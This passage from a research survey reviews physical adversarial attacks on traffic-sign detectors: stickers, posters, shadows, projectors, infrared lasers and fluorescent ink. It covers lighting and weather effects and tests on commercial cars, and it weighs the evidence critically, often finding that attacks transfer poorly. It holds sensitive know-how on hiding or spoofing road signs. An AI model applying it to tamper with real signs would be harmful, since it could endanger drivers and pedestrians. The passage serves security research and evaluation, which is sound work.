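Eykholt and colleagues report that their attacks failed in poor light, from far away or from a sharp angle, because the camera could make out only the sign's shape, general color and lettering, and not the detail of the pattern. They suggest that an attacker might instead fix attachments to the edges of the sign to change its outline, which would remain visible from farther off. The stickers also did badly when the car was so close that part of the sign was out of the picture. The poster didn't have this problem, because some of its pattern was always in view.

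### ShapeShifter and a whole approach

Chen and colleagues produced the strongest result against the early skepticism by applying Expectation over Transformation to Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes many overlapping regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one, so an attacker has to fool the classification in every region that covers the sign. At each step, the program generated the proposed regions, kept them fixed, and adjusted the pattern to raise the score of the attacker's chosen label in all of them at once.

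The team changed only the red part of the sign, which let them use strong colors while keeping the white word STOP readable to people. Of their three designs, one was meant to make the detector classify the sign as a person, another as a sports ball, and the third as anything except a stop sign.

Indoors, they used the same 15 positions as Eykholt's team. The "person" design made the detector label the sign a person in 87% of pictures, and in 93% the detector did not report a stop sign. All three designs failed at 60 degrees, which they attribute to their program not having simulated how a sign is distorted at a steep angle. When they made the patterns fainter, the "person" design's success rate fell from 87% to 13%.

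They then set up the printed signs in a parking lot next to a real stop sign and drove towards them from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. The camera recorded 1,217 frames over the three drives. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame but identified an altered sign as a stop sign in only one. In most frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, and in the rest it usually detected a person or a ball.

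A majority vote could not have corrected these readings, and the misses began far enough away to matter. The detector was close enough to recognize the real sign alongside, but the printing may have contributed to the misses. Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO first detected printed signs, even unaltered ones, from closer than real ones. An unaltered printed sign would therefore have been a better control.

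The "anything except a stop sign" design worked better outdoors than indoors, so outdoor tests are not always harder for the attacker. The detector recognized the stickered sign as a stop sign in four of the 15 indoor pictures, two of them taken from steep angles at 5 feet, but in none of the outdoor frames. On a straight road, a car's camera faces the sign almost directly for most of the approach, so an indoor test with many steep angles can understate an attack's effectiveness as well as overstate it.

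Chen's signs mostly failed against detectors they were not designed to fool. When the team ran seven other public detectors on the indoor pictures, six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the third design, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" design worked better but unevenly, with individual detectors finding a stop sign in anywhere from one to all 15 of its pictures. An attacker could not know in advance which result to expect from a particular car.

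The signs were also easy to notice, and the team expected people to notice them. *Natural AE* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses patterns that look like wear from rain and sun to make the changes less obvious. The paper reports success rates of up to 73.33% indoors and 82.22% outdoors, with changes as small as a third of the largest in earlier work. An attacker can therefore make a printed sign less conspicuous without losing all of its effect, although these too were complete replacement signs.

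Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the detectors in all these tests were trained on a general collection of everyday photographs, in which the stop sign is the only traffic sign. The detectors could mistake a stop sign for a person or a ball, but not for a speed limit sign, because they had no label for one. Since a car's sign reader has to tell many signs apart, success against a general detector is only indirect evidence that an attack would work on a car. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector like the one they attacked.

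### Realistic geometry and lighting

These road tests involved a handful of signs. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a larger test, built from 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. It estimates how a patch on each sign would look in the photograph, so anyone can insert a patch digitally and see whether a detector still finds the sign.

To insert a patch, the program first uses four points on the sign, such as corners, to tilt and shrink the patch to match the camera's view. It then adjusts the lighting, because a patch on a computer screen runs from pure black to pure white, while a sign in a photograph covers a smaller range, especially in shade. The program measures roughly the darkest and lightest levels on the real sign and compresses the patch's colors into that range. To check the realism, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes with different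 lighting, each time with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with the inserted ones.

They then attacked three detectors trained on traffic signs, using Robust Physical Perturbations and a second standard method. The two methods performed about equally well. The attacker knew the detector but had to use one patch for all signs of a type. A 10-by-10-inch patch raised the share of signs that a detector missed or misread by 11 to 18 percentage points. For Faster R-CNN, for example, the share rose from 4.3% to 15.4%.

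The team compared this with the usual shortcut of pasting a drawing of a sign onto a background photograph and rotating it slightly. For octagonal signs, which have the shape of a stop sign, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 97.5% of the simplified pictures and 27.7% of the realistic ones. Against YOLOF, the rates were 86.5% and 18.6%. Against DINO, the newest of the three detectors, the patch succeeded in about 2% of the realistic pictures. These rates include only signs that the detector found without the patch.

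The error from using simplified pictures also varied. A sign type that was easy to attack in the simplified pictures was not reliably easy to attack in the realistic ones, and changing the range of rotation could shift the simplified success rate by 20 to 40 points for many signs. No standard reduction would therefore correct the simplified figures.

Lighting made more difference than geometry. When the team left out the lighting step, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Without that step, a patch keeps its full contrast in a dim scene, which makes it brighter than any printed sticker could be and the attack unrealistically strong.

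Large patches were more effective. Two 10-by-20-inch strips, which Hingun and colleagues describe as close in size to the 2018 stickers, succeeded in 82% to 86% of the realistic pictures on average across all sign shapes. This average includes small signs, where the strips cover most of the face. On a 36-inch stop sign, they cover a little over a third, while the small patch covers about 9%. The benchmark therefore supports the high success rates that Eykholt's team measured with large stickers, but it gives little reason to expect the same from small ones.

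The benchmark uses separate photographs, so it cannot show whether the misses would occur in a row as a car approaches. It also tests only the attacks that existed at the time, which the team says may be far from the best possible.

### What the exchange settled

An attacker who knows the detector and is willing to replace the whole face of the sign can hide the sign from it for almost an entire approach. In 2018, this result disproved the claim that a changing view defeats every printed pattern. Lu's narrower observation that fine patterns fade with distance has held up better. The designs that overcame this fading used large areas of strong color, which people can see.

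None of these experiments showed ordinary stickers hiding a stop sign, at the distance where a car must start braking, from a detector they weren't designed to fool. The sticker tests on detectors began at 9 meters. The ShapeShifter signs worked from much farther away, but they were full posters and mostly failed on other detectors. Later teams tested the same designs in driving simulators and on commercial cars. Others varied the light and weather, which none of the road tests described here had controlled.

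## Sunlight, darkness, rain and fog

The road tests of stop-sign stickers did not control light or weather. Eykholt's team saw its stickers fail in poor light. But poor light and bad weather also make an unaltered sign harder to detect, so they can weaken a sticker's effect and still increase the number of missed signs.

### What each condition does to the picture

Sunlight, mainly through glare, can make a camera record different colors from the ones the attacker computed. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one frame. If the sun is low behind the sign, the camera sets its exposure for the bright sky, and the face of the sign comes out so dark that red paint and a black sticker look much alike. If the sun is behind the car, a glossy sticker can reflect it into the camera, which turns part of the pattern white.

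In the dark, the main problem is noise. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects *N* photons on average varies by about √*N* from frame to frame. Relative to the signal, the noise is 1/√*N*, which grows as the light fades. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports outdoor tests at about 18,000 lux in sunshine and 80 lux at night (lux measures the light falling on a surface). That is 225 times less light, so with the same exposure time the relative noise is 15 times as large. A camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but a car at 30 mph moves 45 centimeters in a thirtieth of a second, which can blur a nearby sign.

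Noise hides fine detail first. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces random noise to a tenth, so a large red octagon can still be recognizable after a pattern a few pixels wide has disappeared. Large areas of strong color should therefore work best in poor light, as they do at a distance.

Headlights can also change how a sticker looks. Most road signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source, so at night they look bright from a car with its headlights on. An ordinary printed sticker scatters the light in all directions, so even its white parts can look dark against the sign. A black and white pattern may look like a few dark blots. An attacker could print on reflective material, but the pattern would then have to work both in daylight and in headlights.

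Rain affects the camera's picture at the sign, in the air and on the windshield. Water darkens paper and leaves a shiny film on the sign that reflects streetlights and headlights. Falling drops scatter light and add faint streaks to the picture. A drop on the windshield bends light, which blurs or displaces a small part of the picture. As the car approaches, the sign moves across the picture and may pass behind a drop for several frames before the wiper clears it. Snow, leaves and dirt can also cover part of the sign.

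### Fog, and why the untouched sign matters

Fog droplets block some of the light coming from the sign and scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a gray veil over the picture. The veil is equally bright over any two points at the same distance, so it does not change the difference between them. The difference shrinks only because less light gets through. At distance *d*, the contrast that remains is the original contrast multiplied by

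exp(−3*d*/*V*)

where *V* is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left.

If the visibility is 100 meters, a sticker keeps 64% of its contrast when seen from 15 meters, about 41% (exp(−0.9)) from 30 meters and 26% from 45 meters. Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the dark parts of the sticker measure 0.1, the light parts 0.9 and the fog 0.8. From 30 meters, the dark parts appear as 0.51 and the light parts as 0.84, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.33.

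The white lettering on the red sign also keeps 41% of its contrast, so fog fades the lettering and the sticker by the same proportion. Chen and colleagues tried a fainter pattern, which mostly failed, but the sign behind it kept its full contrast. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the sticker would work in fog.

An attack's success rate in fog means little unless the detector is also tested on a clean sign in the same fog. If a detector misses a stickered sign in 60% of foggy frames and a clean one in 45%, the sticker has added 15 percentage points to the miss rate, and the fog accounts for the rest. Tests in rain, in glare and at night need the same comparison.

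Fog could nevertheless help a hiding attack, because it shortens the range at which a detector can read any sign. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding. A detector that needs a quarter of the sign's original contrast can read a clean sign from 46 meters when visibility is 100 meters, but only from 23 meters when visibility is 50. At 30 mph, with 15 meters set aside for braking, a car has 46 frames in which to register the sign in the first case and 12 in the second, so the attacker has far fewer frames to spoil in the thicker fog.

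Slowing down cancels this advantage. At 15 mph, the braking distance is about a quarter as long and the car covers half as much ground between frames. Even with 50 meters of visibility, the detector has 57 frames before the car must brake. A wet road would reduce that number somewhat.

### Tests in real light

Tests of DiffSign, an appearing attack, give the clearest comparison of day and night on a road sign. The pattern for a stop sign worked in 85.4% of cases in sunshine (18,000 lux), 74.7% under cloud (about 7,000 lux) and 47.8% at night (80 lux), with most of the loss at longer distances. The success rate of the pattern for a 5 km/h speed limit sign hardly changed, at 97.7% in sunshine, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night.

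Darkness halved the success of one pattern and left the other's almost unchanged, although the method was the same. Whether darkness helps or hinders an attack also depends on the kind of attack. An appearing attack needs the detector to detect something, so a dim picture tends to hinder it. For a hiding attack, every miss counts as a success, including those that darkness alone would have caused. The useful comparison for DiffSign would be a genuine stop sign at night, since the detector may miss many of those as well.

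Photographing unaltered signs for comparison is easy. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests patches along the edges of traffic signs, printed on A4 paper and photographed in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 meters. The team first checked unaltered prints from the same distances and angles, and all four classifiers read every one correctly, so the errors on the altered prints came from the patches. The test covers only daylight and small prints at close range.

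A classifier can do much worse on clean signs. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, photographed three kinds of real traffic sign on a campus, from 0.5 to 1 meter away. They took nine pictures of each sign in each of four situations, and the totals for the three signs were:

| Situation | Signs read correctly, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 |
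| Snow | 14 |
| Bright light | 13 |
| Adversarial patch, no snow or bright light | 8 |

The classifier misread 11 of the 27 pictures even in ordinary conditions. It misread two more in snow, three more in bright light and eight more with the patch. With so few pictures, the small differences could be chance. The paper describes the situations as simulating real-world noise and does not specify whether the snow was natural. The team never photographed a patched sign in snow, so the results do not show whether snow weakens or strengthens a patch's effect.

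Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested their patterns outdoors at different times of day. A small robot car displayed the pattern on a seven-inch screen next to a real sign, to make a second robot car's detector read the sign as "Stop". In the main tests, this worked in 18% to 40% of frames, depending on the sign, compared with 1.3% to 3% for printed versions. The patterns still caused errors outdoors, although the team had computed them for an indoor setting. The paper does not report success rates by time of day, and it mentions room for improvement in very harsh light.

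A screen is a poor guide to how stickers behave because it produces its own light. It looks pale in sunshine and stands out at dusk, whereas a sticker brightens and darkens with the sign. But another of the team's results applies to any pattern generated on a computer. The team trained a small network to imitate how the camera records the screen's colors. Without this network, the patterns worked in simulation but failed every time on the real screen. The lighting step in the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues guards against the same kind of error.

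In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches on car roofs rather than road signs, filming the cars from the tenth floor of a building. They divided the detector's average score for a patched car by its average score for the same car without a patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For a parked gray car, the ratio was almost the same in the sun (0.251) and in the shade (0.255). For a white car, the attack was stronger in the shade, with a ratio of 0.197 compared with 0.285 in the sun.

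In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) printed patterns on clothing to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. They filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 meters away in good and poor light. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 meters of reliable range even when the person wore ordinary clothes. The patterned clothes shortened the range further. The fog calculation suggests the same combined effect, although here the target was a person and the poor visibility came from dim light.

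### Simulated and painted weather

Huang and colleagues also simulated weather and, unlike most studies, reported how often an unpatched person went undetected in the same conditions. They placed a virtual person 8 to 12 meters from a camera that looked steeply down, and generated 3,600 pictures for each pattern. They report peak success rates of 79.17% in foggy rain and on a clear night. The table compares their results for a pattern computed on a detector called D-DETR with the misses for an unpatched person.

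| Simulated condition | Missed without the pattern | Missed with the pattern | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 45.8% | 40.3 |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 76.4% | 45.8 |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 36.1% | 29.2 |
| Fog | 26.4% | 79.2% | 52.8 |
| Fog and rain | 13.9% | 79.2% | 65.3 |

On a clear night, the detector missed almost a third of the people even without an attack. Another pattern produced the night-time peak of 79.17%, so that pattern added about 49 percentage points. With the misses that occur without an attack subtracted, the patterned clothes still did more harm in fog than in sunshine, and less in hard rain.

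The result is weak evidence that fog can help a hiding attack. The clothes covered about 85% of the body, far more than a sticker covers on a sign. The simulated fog must also have been thick, or the detector unusually sensitive to it, because fog with 100 meters of visibility would leave about 74% of the contrast at 10 meters. The detector also missed fewer unpatched people in fog with rain than in fog alone, so the simulator's settings do not form a simple scale from good weather to bad.

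Du and colleagues used software to add snow, rain, fog or autumn colors to photographs and to change the brightness of the sun. They computed some of their car-roof patches with these effects and others without, expecting the first kind to be more robust. In one of their two locations, the patches computed without weather lowered the detector's score by 71% in plain pictures and 62% in pictures with added weather. The patches computed with weather lowered it by 60% and 56%, so they were weaker even in the conditions they had been designed for. The ranking was the same in the other location.

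Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report similar digital tests and also conclude that including weather effects when computing the patches brings no gain. Their physical results are the same as those of Du and colleagues, so the two papers amount to one physical experiment. Their conclusion also depends on the measure. Patches computed without weather effects caused a larger drop in the detector's score, but patches computed with them were slightly stronger as measured by mean average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy.

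The accuracy figures show again why patched pictures must be compared with clean ones. Painted weather alone reduced the detector's accuracy from 56.2% to 34.2%. With a patch on the roof, computed without weather, accuracy was 6.0% in plain pictures and 7.1% in pictures with weather. Although these final accuracies are similar, the patch removed 50 points in plain pictures and only 27 in pictures with weather, because the weather had already removed 22.

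The simulated weather is also crude. Woo and Lee simulate rain with random gray streaks, a blur and a 30% drop in lightness, and fog with pale, half-transparent circles. They leave out wet surfaces, headlights shining on reflective surfaces, and the way fog thickens with distance. Leaving out the effect of distance matters little for a camera far above the ground but a lot for a car driving towards a sign.

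Image noise is easier to imitate. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, added digital noise to everyday photographs that already contained a patch. The photographs were not of road signs. On ResNet-18, a common classifier, one type of noise raised the attack success rate from 46.1% with the patch alone to 78.3%, and the share of pictures labeled correctly fell from 29.8% to 3.4%. On ViT-B/16, a classifier with a newer design, the success rate stayed below 6%.

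The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper gives no accuracy for noise without a patch. The success rate is more informative. The patch alone made ResNet-18 mislabel 70% of the pictures but counted as successful in only 46%, so success must have required more than just any wrong label, and noise alone would be less likely to cause one particular error. These results suggest that noise can make a classifier more vulnerable to a patch. They do not contradict the argument that noise hides fine patterns, since the patches were large and shown close up.

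*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) uses simulated snow as the attack. A program adds snow-like blotches to Street View photographs of real signs, a few at a time, until the classifier misreads the sign. The paper tests partly covered signs only digitally, without printed stickers or real snow.

No one appears to have published a test, even as a preprint, of an adversarial patch filmed on a stop sign in real rain, fog or snow. The tests on commercial cars, described in the next section, took place on sunny days. The effect of bad weather on a sticker attack is therefore unknown, and simulations have produced conflicting results.

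### Attacks that need a particular kind of light

Some attacks use light or weather. They leave less evidence on the sign than a sticker does, or none, but each works only in certain conditions.

In the simplest of these attacks, the attacker places an object so that its shadow falls across the sign in a shape that causes a misreading. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, point out that the object has to stand in front of the sign, where people may notice it. The attack also needs a strong light from one direction. A cloud removes the shadow, and the sun's movement shifts it, so a shadow that works at noon may miss the sign an hour later.

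A projector gives the attacker more control, because it can show any pattern and be switched off. *SLAP* (2020) describes a road test with a projector about 2 meters in front of a stop sign. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, and a phone inside it recorded the sign from 18 meters to about 7 meters away. The test took place shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux.

The dim light mattered because a projector can only add light. Suppose it adds 1,000 lux to parts of the sign. In 120 lux of daylight, those parts become about nine times as bright as the rest. In 18,000 lux of sunshine, they become only 6% brighter, a difference that a camera may barely record. Projection attacks are therefore suited to dusk, night or deep shade. Yuan and colleagues add that a suitable projector costs at least $1,500 and that people can easily trace its beam.

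Some cameras record infrared light, which people cannot see. One attack bounces an infrared laser off the sign to add a pattern to the camera's picture. It fails if the camera has a filter that blocks infrared, and Yuan and colleagues say that most commercial cameras have one. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) examines a related attack on classifiers trained on German and American signs. The attack's goals include making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and the team repeated it at several levels of brightness. Sunlight also contains infrared, so an attacker's beam has to be strong enough to show up against it.

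Yuan and colleagues propose fluorescent ink instead. The ink is almost transparent in ordinary light, but it absorbs ultraviolet light and gives off visible light. An attacker would paint the sign in advance and switch on an ultraviolet lamp as the chosen car approached. A program designs the pattern by choosing the color, size and position of a few circles. It needs only the model's outputs, not its internal settings.

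The team tested the ink on a closed road, with the lamp 2 meters from the sign. A Tesla Model Y recorded the video, but public models on a separate computer read the signs, so the experiment did not test Tesla's own software. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model read the sign correctly with the lamp off, so each sign served as its own comparison. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked at increasing levels of surrounding light.

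| Light on the sign | YOLOv3 reports a false sign | YOLOv3 misses a real sign | Faster R-CNN misses a real sign | GoogleNet, a classifier, misreads a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3% | 91.6% | 87.8% | 100% |
| 500 lux | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.1% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.2% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 93.7% |
| 2,000 lux | 94.1% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 84.0% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 76.2% |

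The 98.31% success rate in low light given in the paper's summary is for false signs, which the researchers created by drawing a simple outline in ink on a blank sign. Hiding a real stop sign was harder and much more sensitive to daylight. Yuan and colleagues suggest that detectors react strongly to marks on a blank sign but can still recognize a real sign with something added.

They also write that the false signs work in clear daylight, but this remains untested. Their brightest test was at 3,000 lux, less than half of what the DiffSign team measured under cloud and a sixth of what it measured in sunshine. YOLOv3 detected the false sign in 98% of frames when the car was standing still, but in 83% at 15 km/h. The lamp has to be close to the sign because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light, and a weaker lamp lowers the success rate. The ink became slightly more visible over five days.

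Yuan and colleagues also mention an attack that imitates raindrops. To use real drops, an attacker would have to control where they landed on the target car's windshield or camera lens and keep them there while the car moved. Wind and wipers would soon change the pattern. An attacker without access to the car would have to rely on the rain forming a harmful pattern by chance.

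## Tests on cars that people can buy

Most experiments described so far used models that anyone can download or train. Carmakers keep their models secret, so an attacker normally has to compute a pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the car. Several teams have tried this on production cars. A few patterns worked on every drive, but in the largest test of attacks meant to hide a sign, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker never worked.

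### Working without the car's model

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) says that an attacker usually does not know the structure or settings of the car's network, has no access to the wiring that carries its data, and can only alter the sign.

A pattern can transfer because networks trained for the same task tend to learn some of the same features. But the search keeps any pattern that fools the surrogate, including patterns that exploit weaknesses no other network shares. Jia and colleagues tried to limit this problem by placing the sign against many backgrounds while computing the pattern.

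An attacker could also buy or rent the right car and test patterns on it, but this is slow because each drive shows only whether the correct icon appeared. In the largest test, 42 drives took over two hours, or about three minutes each. At that pace, 1,000 drives would take 50 hours, whereas a program can make thousands of adjustments on a surrogate in a few minutes.

The remaining option is to extract the model from the car. Wang and colleagues know of no general way to do this, but skilled researchers have managed it for one Tesla.

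### Early tests on single cars

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes work on a Model S running 2018 software. The researchers had broken into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They found its software unencrypted and worked out how the car used its cameras to control the wipers and follow lanes.

They attacked those two functions, not sign reading. When they showed a computed image on a television in front of the windshield, the wipers came on. Stickers on the road led Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Neither attack required access to the target car's computer, so a team that had studied its own car could try the same patterns on other cars with the same software.

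In replies published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said drivers would not encounter a television in front of the windshield and could override the steering at any time. In 2017 and 2018, it had already released updates for the flaw behind a third demonstration, in which the researchers steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla mentioned no fix in its replies about the wipers and lanes. The work supports Eykholt's premise that an attacker could copy a car's model, at least for one car and a very capable team. It is not evidence about whether attacks transfer between models, because the team knew the model it was attacking.

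In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, an electronics company with a car-security unit, tested whether patterns computed on their own classifiers would also fool one unnamed car. They trained the classifiers on German speed limit signs and computed patterns to make one limit look like another. They expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to transfer, and full-size signs are expensive to print, so they screened the patterns first. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 meters away, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to compute the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it could read the clean sign, and the team chose which signs to print from these.

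They then drove the car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and those did so on almost every lap. The signs had already passed the screening, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to arbitrary patterns. But the result suggests that an attacker who can screen patterns easily doesn't need most of them to work.

Morgulis and colleagues counted a missed sign as a failed attack, because they considered ignoring a doubtful sign a reasonable defense. They did count it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute. In a hiding attack, a missed sign is a success, so their 40% cannot be compared with the hiding rates from later tests.

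In 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers had computed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign. Similar stickers fooled the Mobileye camera almost immediately. The researchers then reduced the number of stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. A single two-inch piece of black tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the car read the sign as 85 mph.

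This error could change the car's speed. If the driver double-tapped a lever, the cruise control adopted the speed limit the camera had read. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked.

Digital Trends reported that Intel, which owned Mobileye, disputed that this was an adversarial attack, arguing that the tape might also fool human drivers. The tape was not a computed pattern, and its success weakens the evidence from the stickers, since a camera that misreads a taped 3 may not need a computed pattern to fail.

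Tesla stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020). McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, which did not seem to make the same error, though McAfee calls this testing very limited. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix the older system, so the flaw probably remained in cars already on the road. McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time".

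In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, reported a road sign that researchers had projected from a drone.

Jia and colleagues used YOLO v5 to design several computed patterns for a 40 km/h sign, then tested them on four other public detectors. The pattern meant to hide the sign worked in 71% to 98% of frames, depending on the detector, and in 89.8% on average. A pattern meant to make detectors read the 40 as a 60 transferred much less well, with success rates from 0% to 59%. All the detectors shared the same training set of road signs. A carmaker trains on its own pictures, so the patterns should be harder to transfer to a car.

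The team then drove an unnamed new 2021 car past the printed signs. The car reads only speed limits and displays each one after passing the sign. It displayed the 40 for an untouched sign, but not for a sign with the hiding pattern or for one with a pattern meant to cause any misreading. Jia's team later told Wang's team that it had tried each attack only once, so an ordinary detection error could also explain either result.

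### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general, so they borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, the researchers do not reveal which of these five models they left out. They reported their results to the makers.

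Car 1 reads only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, and Car 2 reads both. The researchers therefore had five functions to attack, using stop signs and 25 mph signs.

Wang's team chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked in physical tests on detectors other than the ones they were designed for. These attacks were developed by teams led by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia. None of those teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. The later failures are therefore unlikely to be due to errors in rebuilding the attacks.

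The team computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions make 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each drive started about 50 meters from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an untouched one. The car approached at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the stop icon did not appear before the car passed the sign. An attack on a 25 mph sign succeeded if the car was not displaying the limit as it passed. The team made three drives for each combination and three for each untouched sign, which the cars displayed every time.

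| Car and function | Combinations that worked on all three drives | Combinations that never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 | 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 | 4 |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 | 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 | 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 | 6 |

The two attacks that succeeded were Eykholt's, computed on Faster R-CNN, and Zhao's, computed on YOLO v5. When the team swapped the surrogate models, both attacks failed on all three drives. An attacker without access to Car 2 could not have known which version to print.

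Car 2 did badly for a production system. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from it on every drive, although in the original papers they had fooled an unfamiliar detector in fewer than half of the frames. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have set the system to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older model, but they could not check either explanation.

They also did not test plain or random stickers of the same size, so Car 2 might simply be bad at reading partly covered signs. However, it read the stop sign correctly with the other four stickers, which counts against that explanation.

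Three of the cars, including Car 2, have sign memory. A one-second view was enough for Car 2 to store a stop sign, so the two successful stickers must have hidden the sign for almost the whole approach. Car 1 has no sign memory but displayed the stop sign on every drive, so sign memory cannot be the only reason the attacks failed. Some sign readers must also be harder to fool than others.

### Comparing the cars with public detectors

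The average success rate over the 30 combinations was 6.67%. Wang and colleagues compare this with 51.6%, the average transfer rate in the three original papers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the original papers counted frames while Wang's team counted drives, and hiding a sign for a whole drive is usually much harder than hiding it in a single frame.

Wang's team also tried the rebuilt attacks on six public detectors and counted frames, which allows a closer comparison with the original figures.

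| Attack | Transfer rate per frame, original paper | Transfer rate per frame, rebuilt attack | Car combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |

The rebuilt attacks transferred in 39.1% of frames on average. Jia's attack had the highest transfer rate in its own paper and the lowest in Wang's test, which used other detectors and a stop sign instead of a speed limit sign. Jia's attack also failed on all four cars. So a transfer rate measured on a few public detectors is a poor guide to how an attack will do elsewhere, even on other public detectors.

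### What three drives can show

Three drives are too few to establish that a particular sticker doesn't work. If a sticker succeeds on a share *p* of drives, and the drives are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³

Three failures in three runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 63%, because a sticker with that rate would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. A sticker that hid a stop sign on half of all drives would be a serious danger, but it would still fail all three runs in one test out of eight. By the same reasoning, the two stickers that worked three times out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%.

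Wang and colleagues reply that more drives were not practical. Driving past each of the 14 signs (two untouched and 12 altered) three times took over two hours per car. They estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. They also point out that two earlier tests on commercial cars, including Jia's, tried each attack only once, and that the detector has many chances to find the sign during a single approach.

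They also reply that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three results were the same, and that identical results need no further confirmation. This is mistaken, because the calculation above works with identical results and shows that three of them prove little.

The 30 combinations taken together are better evidence, because none produced a mixed result, meaning one or two successes in three drives. A sticker that works on half of all drives has a 75% chance of producing one. If five of the combinations had worked half the time, the chance of no mixed results among those five would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If only one had, it would be 25%. The tests could easily have missed one fairly dangerous combination, but probably not many.

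These calculations treat the drives as independent, but the three drives for each combination used the same car and the same printed sign in similar light. The drives are good evidence of whether that sign works in those conditions, but not of whether a new print would work on a cloudy morning.

### How far the results apply

The low speed probably made hiding a sign harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the sign reader had about six times as long to detect the sign as it would in ordinary traffic. A sticker that failed on the roof because the car read the sign in one brief moment might succeed at 30 mph. But slow driving also reduces blur, which keeps both the sign and the pattern sharper.

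The tests also show only how published attacks perform, and a determined attacker could do better. The team computed each pattern on one surrogate at a time, and a pattern computed to fool several at once might transfer better. For the stop sign, both surrogates were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than on road signs.

A stored map could not have helped the cars, because the signs stood only temporarily on a roof. On a public road, a car with such a map might know the speed limit even if its camera missed the sign. But for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including all those tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the cars combine camera data with other sources.

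The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes sales from all five brands on the list, and the team tested only four. Without the untested brand, the share is between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even that range assumes that one model represents everything its maker sells.

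### False signs on two cars

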